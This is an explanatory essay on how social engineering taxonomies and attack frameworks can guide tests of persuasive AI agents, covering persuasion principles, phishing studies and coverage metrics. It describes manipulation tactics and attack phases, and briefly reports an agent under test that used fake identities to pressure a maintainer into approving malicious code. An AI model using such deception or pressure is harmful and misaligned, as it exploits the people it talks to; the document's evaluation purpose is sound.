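# Using social engineering attack taxonomies to evaluate persuasive AI agents

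## Social engineering, manipulation and what a test of a persuasive AI has to cover

A persuasive AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by talking with a person over several turns, sometimes with access to tools such as email or a web browser, and sometimes without anyone checking each step. AI developers and government institutes test these agents to find out whether they would pressure or mislead people. An agent might play on a person's fears, pose as a colleague, or spend a week on friendly chat before asking for anything, and it might combine these tactics in an order nobody has anticipated. Evaluators have the time and money to test only a few of these possibilities, so they need a principled way to choose them.

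Computer security researchers have spent decades classifying the ways attackers talk people into giving up money, passwords or access, and their classifications (taxonomies) are long. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity*, surveyed more than 450 studies and listed 20 methods of attack, 22 media through which an attacker can reach someone, and 43 human vulnerabilities, such as curiosity, inexperience and the wish to be helpful. Taking one item from each list gives 20 × 22 × 43 = 18,920 combinations. Many of these are implausible, such as exploiting gluttony over Bluetooth, but the lists are also incomplete, and Wang and colleagues think a full list of methods is probably impossible because attackers keep inventing new ones. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, reached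 a similar conclusion about the psychological mechanisms an AI could use. So an evaluator can test only a sample of possible attacks, and might use a taxonomy to choose it.

Most of the security taxonomies were written with human attackers in mind. Wang and colleagues allow that the attacker may be a bot, but they were describing attacks, not designing tests of AI systems. The idea that these categories are suitable for choosing such tests is an inference, and it needs separate evidence.

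### Social engineering

Social engineering means using influence or deception to get a person to reveal information or take an action that serves an attacker. This definition is a compromise between many others. In *Towards an Ontological Model Defining the Social Engineering Domain*, Mouton, Leenen and colleagues (2014) collected 15 definitions from the security literature, one of them a near-duplicate, and found little agreement. Some mention only information about an organisation, others are about breaking into computer networks, and one is broad enough to cover any skilful steering of people into action. The only element they found in every definition was that someone exploits a person to get unauthorised information or to get something done.

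Official definitions vary in the same way. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes one definition that covers only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password, and another that adds unauthorised access and fraud. An evaluator who adopted the narrow definition would have no reason to check whether an agent can talk an employee into approving a payment. Mouton and colleagues' definition requires the interaction, the persuasion or the request to involve something computer-related. Every conversation with an AI meets that condition, so it doesn't narrow the scope of an AI test.

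Attacks come in several standard forms. In phishing, attackers send a deceptive message to many people, usually in the name of a source the recipients trust. Spear phishing is a tailored version, aimed at a single person or a select group and filled with details that make it convincing (Government of Canada, *Protecting your organization against social engineering*, 2023). Vishing is phishing by voice. *Phishing* (2021), a leaflet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, adds that attackers use voice to draw the victim into a conversation and build trust, which is hard to do with a mass email. In pretexting, attackers invent an identity or a situation, the pretext, that makes a request seem legitimate.

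All four are techniques, the forms an attack can take. A tactic is the psychological influence an attack relies on, such as authority, urgency or reciprocity (the psychologist Robert Cialdini's term is "principle of influence"). In a case that Mouton and colleagues describe, someone rings a call centre, claims to be a client, and asks for that client's details. The technique is pretexting, because the caller has invented an identity. The tactic is authority, because the supposed client appears entitled to the information. If the caller had kept the false identity but relied on a deadline instead, the technique would still be pretexting, but the tactic would be urgency.

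Security writers do not keep the two words distinct. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual analysis of security incidents, calls pretexting a tactic. Mouton and colleagues criticize earlier taxonomies for mixing techniques, levers, media and phases of an attack. This mixing causes a problem for test designers. If one list includes "email", "impersonation" and "authority", a single message can match all three, and the number of matches no longer means much.

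### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Researchers who study AI influence mostly come from outside security and use different terms. El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation. They define persuasion as shaping what someone believes or does in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Some authors also count threats and force as persuasion, while others reserve the word for appeals to reason.

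On this account, deception is manipulation that causes a false belief. Manipulation can also work without deception, as when someone uses a friend's guilt to get a favour but says nothing untrue. Coercion, by contrast, leaves the person no acceptable alternative, as with a threat of violence.

The borders between these categories are blurry. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming a client about their body. Threats are also hard to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues exclude physical coercion from their scope but include threats in their list of manipulative strategies, and the Canadian guidance names threats among the ordinary means by which attackers hook a victim. An evaluator who excluded threats as "coercion" would therefore omit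 a common attack tactic.

Manipulation and social engineering overlap but are not the same. A chatbot that exploits a lonely user's feelings to change their political opinion is manipulating them, but the user hasn't handed anything over or done anything for an attacker. An attacker using a false identity may give calm, orderly reasons for a request that would be good reasons if the identity were real, so the only deception is the identity itself. Security taxonomies are therefore likely to be more useful for testing agents that try to obtain information or get someone to act than for testing agents that try to change someone's mind.

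### Harm from the process, harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from influence. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages a person's ability to decide for themselves even if nothing bad follows. Outcome harm is the resulting damage, such as lost money, an injury or a leaked password. Either can occur alone. A manipulative appeal that fails causes only process harm, while honest advice to eat better causes only outcome harm if it leads to an eating disorder.

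The case for focusing on process is partly practical. Whether an outcome is harmful depends on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The process is also easier to observe before a system has any users. But the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so evidence about process alone does not settle whether a system breaks the law. Security teams also tend to focus on outcomes. They consider the damage done when an employee gives away the password, regardless of how the employee reasoned.

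Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned the distinction into two measurements in a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants. Propensity, their stand-in for process harm, is how often a model uses manipulative cues, meaning instances of manipulation that a judge can spot in a reply and count:

propensity = replies containing at least one manipulative cue ÷ all replies

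Propensity is the share of a model's replies that contain at least one cue. If 20 of 200 replies do, propensity is 10%, even if some of them contain three. Efficacy, the stand-in for outcome harm, is how much the AI changes what people believe or do, compared with people who never talked to it. Akbulut and colleagues gave the comparison group written cards that argued for one side, and reported the difference as an odds ratio. If 30 of 100 people sign a petition after talking with the AI (odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43) and 20 of 100 sign after reading the cards (20 to 80, or 0.25), the odds ratio is 0.43 ÷ 0.25, or about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

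Propensity measures how often a model manipulates, and efficacy measures how much it changes people's minds. A clumsy model can manipulate constantly without persuading anyone. Because even a model with a propensity of zero can change minds with good arguments, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy and do not attribute all of it to manipulation. They also found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so an evaluator cannot infer one from the other.

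### How an agent differs from a phishing email

A company can test how its staff respond to phishing by sending the same email to a thousand employees, and it knows exactly what each of them saw. A persuasive agent writes something different for each person and responds to what that person has just said.

El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why this changes the risk. An AI can adjust its approach in real time as the user responds. Long exchanges let it influence the user in steps too small to notice. And no human reviews the enormous number of conversations where this could happen. Memory adds to the first two, since an agent can later draw on a worry or preference the user mentioned earlier.

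Human attackers already use live conversation. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers the break-ins that this Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. Voice phishing was the way in for 11% of them and email phishing for 6%, down from 14% the year before. The balance is different in Verizon's larger collection of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from many contributors, where 16% began with phishing and 6% with pretexting, which attackers often carry out by voice. Neither set of figures shows that talking persuades better than writing. Mandiant notes that interactive attacks hold up better against automated defences, and that alone could lead attackers to use the phone.

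Tools widen the gap further because an agent with a browser and an email account can look up its target, open accounts in other names and contact third parties. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent under test had used fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer spotted the code and refused.

Each test therefore has to be a situation rather than a message. The test designer sets the agent's goal, role and tools, the person it faces and the length of the exchange, and the agent determines the rest. A taxonomy can be used to choose the situations beforehand or to label the agent's behaviour afterwards, but one that works well for one purpose may work poorly for the other.

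### Coverage

In software testing, coverage in its simplest form is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Suppose a payroll program has 100 lines, 10 of which calculate overtime. If every test uses an employee who worked no overtime, those 10 lines never run and coverage cannot exceed 90%. The tests may all pass even if the program calculates overtime pay incorrectly.

For a persuasive agent, coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of situation and behaviour that a set of tests includes. As in software testing, covering something once does not show that it works reliably. A line of code can run correctly on one input and fail on the next, and an agent that refuses to pose as a bank official in one conversation may agree to do so in another.

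The analogy with code coverage fails because a program has a definite number of lines, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways to influence a person. The total has to come from a taxonomy, so the score depends on which one the evaluator picks. Akbulut and colleagues count eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes an experiment on warning users about manipulation, uses a list of 17 tactics. Even if each of the eight cues matched a different one of the 17 tactics, tests covering all eight would cover only 8 ÷ 17, or 47%, of the longer list.

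The eight cues do not include authority, the tactic used in the call-centre case. On a plain reading, an agent that politely pretended to be the client and asked for the details would score zero for manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues list false authority and misrepresented identity under deception, but neither is among the eight cues.

Each category added to a test multiplies the number of combinations to cover. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation over several turns, criticizes earlier benchmarks for covering manipulative strategies incompletely. One of them, ChatbotManip, tests eight strategies in four everyday scenarios, or 32 combinations. Adding three media and five goals would bring the total to 480, even without varying the target. A raw coverage percentage also counts every combination equally, although some are far more likely or damaging than others.

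### Three views of what to test

There are three main views on how evaluators should choose tests. The first is to sort tests by psychological tactic, so that they cover authority, urgency, reciprocity and the rest. The second is to describe the whole attack, including the attacker's goal, the medium, the pretext and the target, on the view that a tactic means little out of context. The third relies less on categories and measures what people believe and do after talking to an agent. Much of the disagreement is about facts. Sorting by tactic makes most sense if the tactic largely determines whether people fall for a fraudulent message. Field experiments on phishing offer evidence on this, provided that success rates for emails are informative about conversational agents. Counting manipulative cues is easier than measuring people, but it is an adequate substitute only if the counts predict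 an AI's effect on them. The cost of measuring people depends partly on whether language models can replace the human targets and judges. If agents deceive people without being told to, tests that order an agent to use a given tactic will miss part of the danger, however complete the list of tactics.

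## The case for sorting tests by psychological tactic

To sort tests by tactic, an evaluator lists psychological tactics, writes at least one situation in which an agent could use each of them, and records what the agent does. The list can be short because frauds that look different can exploit the same habits. A street hustler, a phishing email and a fake call from a bank may all depend on the victim's habit of deferring to someone official. If the same few habits are behind most frauds, an evaluator can cover the tactics, even though covering all 18,920 combinations in Wang and colleagues' survey is infeasible.

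A judge can also spot a tactic in a transcript, such as a made-up deadline, without waiting for anyone to lose money. This is easier than spotting one in real emails, because the test designer wrote the situation and knows whether the deadline exists. A list of tactics makes omissions easy to see as well. Sorting forty transcripts by tactic might show, for example, that none involves a favour.

The lists of tactics were written with salespeople, fraudsters and hackers in mind. It is reasonable to infer that they also apply to AI if the tactics work because of the victim's psychology, since the victim is still human.

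### Three lists of tactics

*How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks* (Jones, Armstrong and colleagues) summarises three lists that security researchers often use. The best known is Cialdini's six principles of influence. People tend not to question authority. They copy the people around them (social proof) and trust people they like or resemble (liking and similarity). They feel bound by their earlier promises (commitment and consistency) and obliged to return favours (reciprocation). They also react emotionally when time or supply is running out (scarcity).

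Gragg compiled a list of seven psychological triggers in 2003 from writing on persuasion and social engineering. Authority and reciprocation are the same as Cialdini's. Integrity and consistency is close to Cialdini's commitment, but adds that people usually assume others are honest. The other four are strong affect, a heightened emotion such as fear or excitement that crowds out careful thought; overloading, giving someone more information than they can process; deceptive relationships, in which the attacker builds a false bond, for instance by mentioning a common enemy; and diffusion of responsibility and moral duty, in which people feel that they won't carry the blame alone or that helping is right.

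Stajano and Wilson published seven principles of scams in 2011, based on the methods of street hustlers. Two of them, social compliance and herd, are authority and social proof under other names. Distraction means that people fix on whatever has caught their interest and miss what the scammer is doing. Time means that they reason badly under a deadline, and need and greed that they question an offer less if they badly want it. Kindness is the willingness to help a stranger. Dishonesty is the least obvious of the seven: a victim who has joined in something shady is open to further exploitation and unlikely to go to the police. (Some accounts of the list have "deception" in place of kindness.)

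The best argument for this view is that the lists overlap. Gragg's overlap with Cialdini is weaker evidence, since anyone who reads the persuasion literature will come across Cialdini's ideas. Stajano and Wilson started by studying hustlers and still arrived at authority and the influence of the crowd. Cialdini's six principles remain in use, and *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) lists exactly these six as the techniques that phishing emails often use.

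### From twenty entries to five

Together, the lists have 20 entries, and a designer who used them all would test authority three times. In 2015, Ferreira, Coventry and Lenzini merged them. They compared entries in pairs, asking in which situations each one would be what made a deception work, and defined three possible relations:

- A = B (equality) if the descriptions mean the same thing and the two entries work in exactly the same situations.
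- A ⊂ B (inclusion) if B works wherever A does, and in other situations too.
- A ~ B (overlap) if they share some situations but each also works in some where the other does not.

The researchers combined equivalent entries into a single principle. When one entry included another, they folded the narrower one into the broader one. When two entries overlapped, they examined them more closely and either merged them or kept them separate.

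Authority was easy to merge because all three lists describe it in much the same way. Diffusion of responsibility is a special case of the herd principle, which is a special case of social proof, so Ferreira and colleagues put both under social proof. They put dishonesty under commitment, on the grounds that someone who has taken an illegal first step feels bound to see it through. They put reciprocation there too, because returning a favour means honouring an obligation, and kept "reciprocation" in the merged principle's name only because earlier researchers had always listed it separately.

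They placed scarcity under distraction, reasoning that someone worried about missing out ignores everything else. They also placed need and greed under distraction, except in cases that involved dishonesty, which overlapped with commitment. Jones and colleagues later turned the five principles into questions for coding phone calls, and also put time pressure, overloading and strong emotion under distraction.

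| Merged principle | Cialdini | Gragg | Stajano and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authority | Authority | Social compliance |
| Social proof | Social proof | Diffusion of responsibility | Herd |
| Liking, similarity and deception | Liking and similarity | Deceptive relationships | Deception (or kindness) |
| Commitment, reciprocation and consistency | Commitment and consistency; reciprocation | Integrity and consistency; reciprocation | Dishonesty; part of need and greed |
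| Distraction | Scarcity | Overloading; strong affect | Distraction; time; part of need and greed |

Ferreira and colleagues made all these comparisons from the descriptions and examples that came with each list. They had no experiment showing that reciprocation works only where commitment does. Their idea of distraction is also very broad. If a tactic counts as distraction because it fixes attention on one thing at the expense of others, authority arguably counts too.

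The merger can hide a failure to test urgency and reciprocity, two of the tactics an evaluator would most want to test. Suppose a designer writes five situations, one each for an agent to pose as an official, say that everyone else has agreed, flatter the user, remind the user of a promise, and tempt the user with a prize. They cover all five merged principles, because the prize counts as distraction. But they cover only four of Cialdini's six, or 67%, because none involves a deadline, a shortage or a favour.

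Reciprocity and commitment also need different tests, because an agent must first give the user something to exploit reciprocity, but must first get the user to say or do something to exploit commitment. A designer could keep the five principles as headings and list the original 20 entries beneath them. This makes the list longer, but lets the designer see when no test uses a deadline.

The merged list has since changed. In *Persuasion*, Ferreira and Teles (2019) had two researchers work through the comparison independently. The resulting five principles are authority, social proof, deception, distraction and integrity, so liking and reciprocity no longer appear in the names.

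### What researchers found in real attacks

Several studies have counted the psychological tactics used in real attacks. A few tactics recur across frauds, but the studies differ on which are the most common.

Ferreira and colleagues applied their five principles to 52 phishing emails from their own inboxes and the internet. Thirty were meant to steal data, 15 spread malware and 7 were frauds that promised money or prizes. The researchers broke each email into elements, such as text passages and images, and noted the principles in each. The most common principle was "liking, similarity and deception", followed by distraction, while social proof barely appeared. The mix depended on the email's goal. Emails that tried to steal data often paired liking with authority. The fraud emails, which tended to be personal and written in the first person, relied more on commitment.

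Akbar (2014), in *Analysing persuasion principles in phishing emails*, used Cialdini's original six principles and found a different order of frequency. The study began with 8,444 suspicious emails that people reported to a Dutch organisation from August to December 2013. Removing emails in Dutch, false alarms and duplicates left 207. Authority appeared in 96% of these, scarcity in 41%, liking in 22%, consistency in 17%, reciprocation in 10% and social proof in 5%.

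*On the anatomy of social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, analyses 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers. It splits each scenario into steps, each a single interaction between attacker and target. Here too, attackers used authority much more often than any other tactic. Steps that used one tactic were more common than steps that used several.

Jones and colleagues studied phone calls, the attacks that most resemble a conversation with an agent. They used 68 articles and videos to collect 86 real calls in which someone tried to get information or money. Authority appeared in 95% of the calls, social proof in 91%, distraction in 90%, liking in 76% and commitment in 26%. So a typical call used four of the five principles. This is consistent with Bullée and colleagues' result if attackers use one tactic at a time but add others during the conversation. In that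 case, a test that scores an agent one reply at a time will understate how many tactics it uses on the same person.

Jones and colleagues also found that the calls used only 14 of the 31 possible combinations of the five principles (2⁵ − 1). The most common combination, every principle except commitment, accounted for 48% of calls, and the top three together accounted for about 76%. If agents followed the same pattern, an evaluator could cover most calls by concentrating on three combinations.

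### Why the rankings disagree

Social proof appears in 5% of the emails Akbar studied and 91% of the phone calls Jones and colleagues studied. Liking ranks first in one set of emails and a distant third in another. *The persuasive phish* (2016) already called the findings conflicting, and they still conflict. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2025) coded whole emails and ranked distraction first.

Part of the explanation is what each researcher collected. About half of Akbar's emails were about a problem with the recipient's account. Of those, 68% used scarcity, usually by threatening to close or restrict the account, compared with 15% of the other emails. If only a quarter of the collection had been about accounts, scarcity would have appeared in roughly 0.25 × 68% + 0.75 × 15%, or 28% of emails instead of 41%, without any change in how attackers write. Bullée and colleagues' scenarios have a different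 bias because they come from books by social engineers, who choose attacks that make good stories.

The studies also counted different things. Ferreira and colleagues counted each element that used a tactic, while Akbar recorded only whether each tactic appeared in an email. For an email with one bank logo and four separate friendly remarks, the first method would record authority once and liking four times, while the second would record each once. The part of the email studied also matters. *Unmasking persuasion in phishing*, a study of 200 emails from a ten-year period, found distinct differences between the tactics in subject lines and those in the full text.

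Definitions probably matter most. Akbar counted any logo, signature or image that made an email look official as authority. Phishing emails usually impersonate a trusted organisation, so under this definition the share using authority is bound to be close to 100%. That figure mostly reflects impersonation, and is little evidence of whether the writers gave orders or threatened punishment. Jones and colleagues would class some of the same material as liking, because that is where their questions put "proof" that the caller is genuine.

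Their high figure for social proof has a similar origin. They asked between five and nine questions about each principle, 34 in all, and marked a principle as present if the answer to any of its questions was "yes". One of the social proof questions is whether the victim could reasonably expect some benefit from complying, so a call that promises a refund counts as social proof even if the caller mentions no one else. The same promise also counts as distraction, which has a nearly identical question. One of the liking questions is whether the caller and the victim are the same gender. Jones and colleagues present the prevalence of social proof as a real difference between phone and email attacks, and note that it came mostly from callers stressing benefits. The finding is therefore about promises of benefit, which most test designers would not classify as social proof.

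The one-"yes" rule raises all the figures, especially for principles with many questions. If each question had an independent 20% chance of a "yes", a principle with five questions would count as present in 67% of calls (1 − 0.8⁵) and one with nine questions in 87% (1 − 0.8⁹). Distraction has nine questions, but authority came first with only five, so the number of questions can't explain authority's rank.

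A single category can also cover tactics that need separate tests. The callers said they belonged to a reputable institution and were entitled to the information, but they rarely claimed authority over the victim. An agent posing as the user's boss and one posing as a clerk at the user's bank both count as using authority, but a model might refuse one role and accept the other, so a designer needs to test both.

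Sorting tests by tactic depends on different judges recognising the same tactic, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Jones and colleagues had two people code every call and reported agreement of 0.64 on the G scale, just above their threshold of 0.6. For yes-or-no questions, G is twice the share of matching answers minus one, so the coders agreed on about 82% of answers and differed on about six of the 34 questions per call. Jones and colleagues then picked one coder's answers at random for the analysis. Because one "yes" decides whether a principle is present, some of those differences could have changed the results. Akbar coded all 207 emails alone and called this the study's greatest limitation, since readers may disagree about whether an email is likeable. Ferreira and colleagues gave no agreement figure for their 52 emails.

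An evaluator could expect judges to agree more often on narrow questions than on broad ones. For example, when the test designer has set the facts, judges can check whether the agent stated a deadline that does not exist, but they must rely far more on their own judgment to decide whether it used distraction.

### Common tactics and successful ones

These rankings show how often attackers use each tactic, not how well it works, so they don't justify giving most of the tests to authority. Attackers may repeat a tactic because it is easy or because everyone else uses it. Pasting a logo into an email, for example, takes seconds. Jones and colleagues say they did not measure effectiveness, and Ferreira and colleagues had no success rates for the combinations they found.

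Researchers need data on failed attacks as well as successful ones to compare how well tactics work. Suppose attackers send 950 emails that use authority and 50 that don't, and 2% of the first group and 6% of the second succeed. Authority then appears in 19 of the 22 successful emails, or 86%, even though emails without it succeed three times as often. *Quantifying Persuasion* (Lawall, 2025) reports that scarcity was the most frequent tactic in 300 phishing samples but did not significantly predict whether users were compromised.

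There is no baseline of honest messages. Real banks put logos on their emails, and real employers set deadlines. Akbar suggested looking for authority in ordinary email as a comparison. Without such a baseline, nobody can say whether a tactic indicates fraud or is just common in business correspondence, and an evaluator who penalises an agent for every mention of authority or time may be penalising normal office language.

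Tactics that human attackers rarely use also deserve attention, because they may be rare for reasons that don't apply to AI. Jones and colleagues suggest that callers seldom do favours or exploit earlier commitments because this would seem odd in an unexpected call from a stranger. But an AI assistant may have spent an hour helping the user with a tax return before it asks for anything, so an appeal to reciprocity could seem natural. Someone who allocated tests by how often human attackers use each tactic would give reciprocity very few.

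The counts support the claim that the same tactics recur, but they give an evaluator little basis for weighting those tactics. An evaluator can still use a list of tactics to find gaps in a set of tests, since that requires only that each tactic be possible.

### A map of mechanisms for AI

El-Sayed and colleagues produced the closest equivalent for AI in 2024. They reviewed research in fields from psychology to political science, held workshops with philosophers, linguists, neuroscientists and economists, and kept the mechanisms that the literature clearly linked to persuasion. The resulting map has six mechanisms, under which they list 37 features of a model that contribute to them:

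- Trust and rapport includes politeness, flattery, mirroring the user's behaviour, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users whether or not they are right.
- Anthropomorphism covers whatever makes a system seem human, such as saying "I", having a name or simulating emotion. Five of its nine features, among them gaze and gesture, matter only for a robot or an avatar.
- Personalisation means adapting to what the system knows about a user's preferences, views, mood or personality.
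- Deception and lack of transparency includes false identities and fake expertise.
- Manipulative strategies include fearmongering, guilt, threats, social pressure, empty promises and gaslighting, which is undermining someone's sense of reality.
- Alteration of the choice environment is about how options appear, for example by leaving out relevant facts or adding a poor option that makes another look better.

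El-Sayed and colleagues also rank the six mechanisms by how likely each is to damage a person's ability to decide. Deception and manipulative strategies rank highest, and personalisation ranks lowest because tailoring a good argument to its audience does no harm in itself. They describe the ranking as inexact and invite others to contest it. Still, it gives evaluators a reason to test some mechanisms more than others, and unlike the security counts, it doesn't depend on what human attackers prefer.

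Two proposals from El-Sayed and colleagues amount to sorting tests by tactic. Red teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, could work on one mechanism at a time, for instance by repeatedly trying to elicit gaslighting. A language model could also use the map's definitions to label manipulation in other models' replies, though El-Sayed and colleagues warn that people have fooled safety classifiers that had few or no examples to learn from.

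The map and the security lists only partly match. Fake expertise corresponds to authority, social pressure to social proof, and shared interests to liking. But the map has no feature called urgency, scarcity, reciprocity or commitment. Cialdini's six principles, in turn, don't cover gaslighting or misleading arrangements of options, so using both lists gives better coverage than using either one.

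The map also mixes features at different levels, the fault that Mouton and colleagues found in older security taxonomies. A judge can point to flattery or a threat in a transcript, but "Ability to generate believable responses irrespective of context", which the map lists under deception, is a general capability of the model, and no single reply is an instance of it. Before using the map to score conversations, an evaluator has to select the features that a judge can see in a transcript.

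Later lists of manipulative cues were developed from this map. One of them has eight cues, which Akbulut, who co-wrote the map, and colleagues counted in the replies of Google's Gemini model. That list includes false urgency, which is not in the map.

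## The case for describing the whole attack

An evaluator can use a list of tactics to notice that no test involves authority. But adding a single test is enough for the category to count as covered, even though authority can appear in very different situations. For example, an agent could pose as an employee of the user's bank in three tests. In the first, it sends one email. In the second, it phones the user, who can ask questions. In the third, it chats with the user for a month and asks for nothing until the last day. A model might pass one of these tests and fail another, because the email needs only one false claim, the caller has to invent more details whenever the user asks for them, and a month of chat gives the agent time to learn what worries the user.

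A longer conversation is more likely to include deception, even if the chance of it in each reply stays the same. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of claiming a false identity in any one reply. A single-reply test would catch this once in 100 runs on average. If replies were independent, a conversation of 100 replies would contain at least one such claim 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Human attackers also use the same tactics in different ways. The three combinations of tactics that Jones and colleagues found most often in phone scams overlap heavily, but callers carried them out differently. An evaluator who accounts for this variation describes every part of an attack and lists the tactic as one of them.

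### The parts of an attack

Mouton and colleagues proposed a model of this kind in 2014, and an evaluator could use it as a form to fill in. Every attack has:

- one social engineer, who may be a person or a group
- one target, which may be a person or an organisation
- one medium, such as email, the telephone or a flash drive
- one goal, which is financial gain, unauthorised access or disruption of a service
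- one or more tactics, from a list that matches Cialdini's six principles
- one or more techniques, such as phishing, pretexting or baiting (leaving something tempting for the target to find).

The model also sorts attacks by how the two sides communicate. In two-way communication, the attacker and target exchange messages. In one-way communication, the target cannot reply, as with bulk text messages or a letter without a return address. Communication is indirect if the attacker never contacts the target, who instead comes across an object or web page the attacker has prepared.

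Separate entries let a test designer change one part of an attack at a time. If the attacker in the call-centre case keeps the pretexting and the appeal to authority but sends a letter that the worker can't answer, the test no longer shows how the attacker handles awkward questions. Mouton and colleagues say that any tactic, technique and goal can be combined with any of the three kinds of communication. They base this on their definitions, not on a count of real attacks, so some combinations may be very rare.

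### What earlier taxonomies mixed up

Mouton and colleagues developed the model after criticising five earlier taxonomies, mainly for mixing different parts of an attack. Harley's 1998 list puts "direct psychological manipulation" beside masquerading and searching through rubbish, although an attacker could combine the last two with almost any tactic. Harley also listed seven weaknesses in users, including greed, curiosity and apathy. These help explain why people fall for attacks, but one attack can exploit several of them, so they don't identify the attack.

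In 2011, Mohd Foozy and colleagues divided attacks into human-based and technical. Mouton and colleagues object that the human-based entries are techniques that attackers use together in one attack, and that technical entries such as email and websites are media. Another entry, denial of service, brings a system down without deceiving anyone. In 2013, Tetri and Vuorinen described three dimensions of social engineering, which are persuasion, fabrication and data gathering. Mouton and colleagues would count persuasion as a tactic and the other two as techniques.

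The remaining two taxonomies were too narrow. Laribee's 2006 attack model allowed only one technique per attack, but attackers often combine techniques. An evaluator who gives each conversation with an agent a single label makes the same mistake. The model also assumed that the attacker must build a relationship with the victim, though many attackers don't need the victim's trust for long. Ivaturi and Janczewski's 2011 taxonomy organised techniques well but covered only direct contact, so it left out attacks such as leaving an infected flash drive in a car park.

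That flash drive also exposes a gap in Mouton and colleagues' model. They classify its tactic as social validation, because the finder may feel obliged to look for the owner, but they also say the attack depends on the finder's curiosity to succeed. Curiosity isn't among the model's six tactics and has no other place in it. Wang and colleagues criticised the model for this in 2021, saying that it omits human vulnerability and deception and doesn't specify how its parts relate. Their alternative has 11 concepts and 22 relations. A test designer needs at least the vulnerability concept, since an agent may treat a confident user and a frightened one differently.

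### Adding time

Mouton and colleagues called their model an ontology, which is a formal definition of the things in a field and how they relate. This kind of ontology lists the parts of an attack but not their order. Reciprocity, for example, works only if the favour comes before the request, but the entry "reciprocity" would be the same in either order.

To add order, Mouton, Malan and colleagues, in *Social Engineering Attack Framework*, started from a cycle that the former hacker Kevin Mitnick had described in a 2002 book. Mitnick's cycle has four phases: research, developing rapport and trust, exploiting trust, and using the information. Mouton and colleagues thought it too vague. It takes the goal and the target as given, has no phase for preparation, and omits what the attacker does to keep the victim from becoming suspicious afterwards. They also dropped the last phase, because an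 attacker who logs in with a stolen password is no longer influencing a person. Their replacement has six phases:

1. **Attack formulation:** the attacker chooses a goal and a target.
2. **Information gathering:** the attacker collects information and judges whether it is enough.
3. **Preparation:** the attacker makes a plan, including the medium, the tactics and any pretext.
4. **Developing a relationship:** the attacker makes contact and builds trust.
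5. **Exploiting the relationship:** the attacker brings the target into a suitable emotional state and makes the request.
6. **Debriefing:** the attacker returns the target to a normal state of mind, then either stops or goes back to an earlier phase.

Mouton and colleagues applied the framework to a fraud from April 2013. An administrative assistant at a French multinational received an email about an invoice. A few minutes later, a caller posing as one of the company's vice presidents told the assistant to process the invoice, which was malware. Because the model allows only one medium per attack, they describe this as two attacks with the same target, goal and tactics (authority and consistency). The email was one-way communication, while the call was two-way, and the email succeeded as long as the assistant didn't delete it.

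Someone sorting by tactic would have recorded only authority and consistency. The longer description also shows that the email prepared the assistant for the call. An evaluator who tested an agent on the email and the call separately could miss this, because the email achieves little by itself and the caller would have no invoice to refer to. A single test covering both media would be better.

The case also shows that separate entries don't guarantee consistent labels. Mouton and colleagues list phishing as the technique for both halves, although the caller invented an identity, and they label that pretexting in the call-centre case. An evaluator would need written rules for filling in the form and a second person to check the results.

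*Cyber Social Engineering Kill Chain* criticises Mitnick's cycle as too general for defenders to act on, and connects the stages of social engineering to existing frameworks for cyberattacks. This approach suits a security team deciding where to interrupt an attack. An evaluator mostly needs to know when in a conversation an agent began to deceive or pressure someone, and the six phases are detailed enough for that.

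### Templates for repeatable tests

*Social Engineering Attack Examples, Templates and Scenarios* (Mouton, Leenen and Venter, 2016) turned the framework into something closer to a test set, to let researchers repeat an attack on paper and compare results without deceiving anyone. News reports were a poor basis for this because they usually cover the victim and the damage, but seldom how the attacker chose the target, gathered information or calmed the victim afterwards. Researchers had to guess the missing steps.

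A template describes every phase of an attack but leaves the specific people and objects open. Mouton and colleagues found that attacks with similar communication, media, goals, tactics and techniques also went through similar steps, so one template could represent several cases. One template, for example, covers fake parking tickets, restaurant posters and job leaflets that all send people to a malicious website. There are ten templates: four for two-way communication, three for one-way and three for indirect. Mouton and colleagues drew them from news articles, technical reports, research, blogs and films, and chose them to differ from each other. Nothing suggests that they reflect how often each kind of attack occurs or how much damage it does.

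Mouton and colleagues used three of the templates to check a detection model. The thesis *Social Engineering Attack Detection Model* presents three versions of the model, which is a decision tree for someone who has received a request. Its questions include whether the person has the authority to grant the request and whether a third party can confirm who is asking. In one scenario, a stranger asks a cleaner for access to the management floor. The cleaner checks with an employee there, who says the stranger doesn't work on that floor, and the attack fails. The other two attacks also fail.

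This is weak evidence that the decision tree works, because the researchers supplied all the cleaner's answers. All three requests were also attacks, so refusing every request would have done just as well, although it would make a cleaner's job impossible. Tests of AI agents therefore need to include honest agents too, such as one that does work for the bank it says it is calling from.

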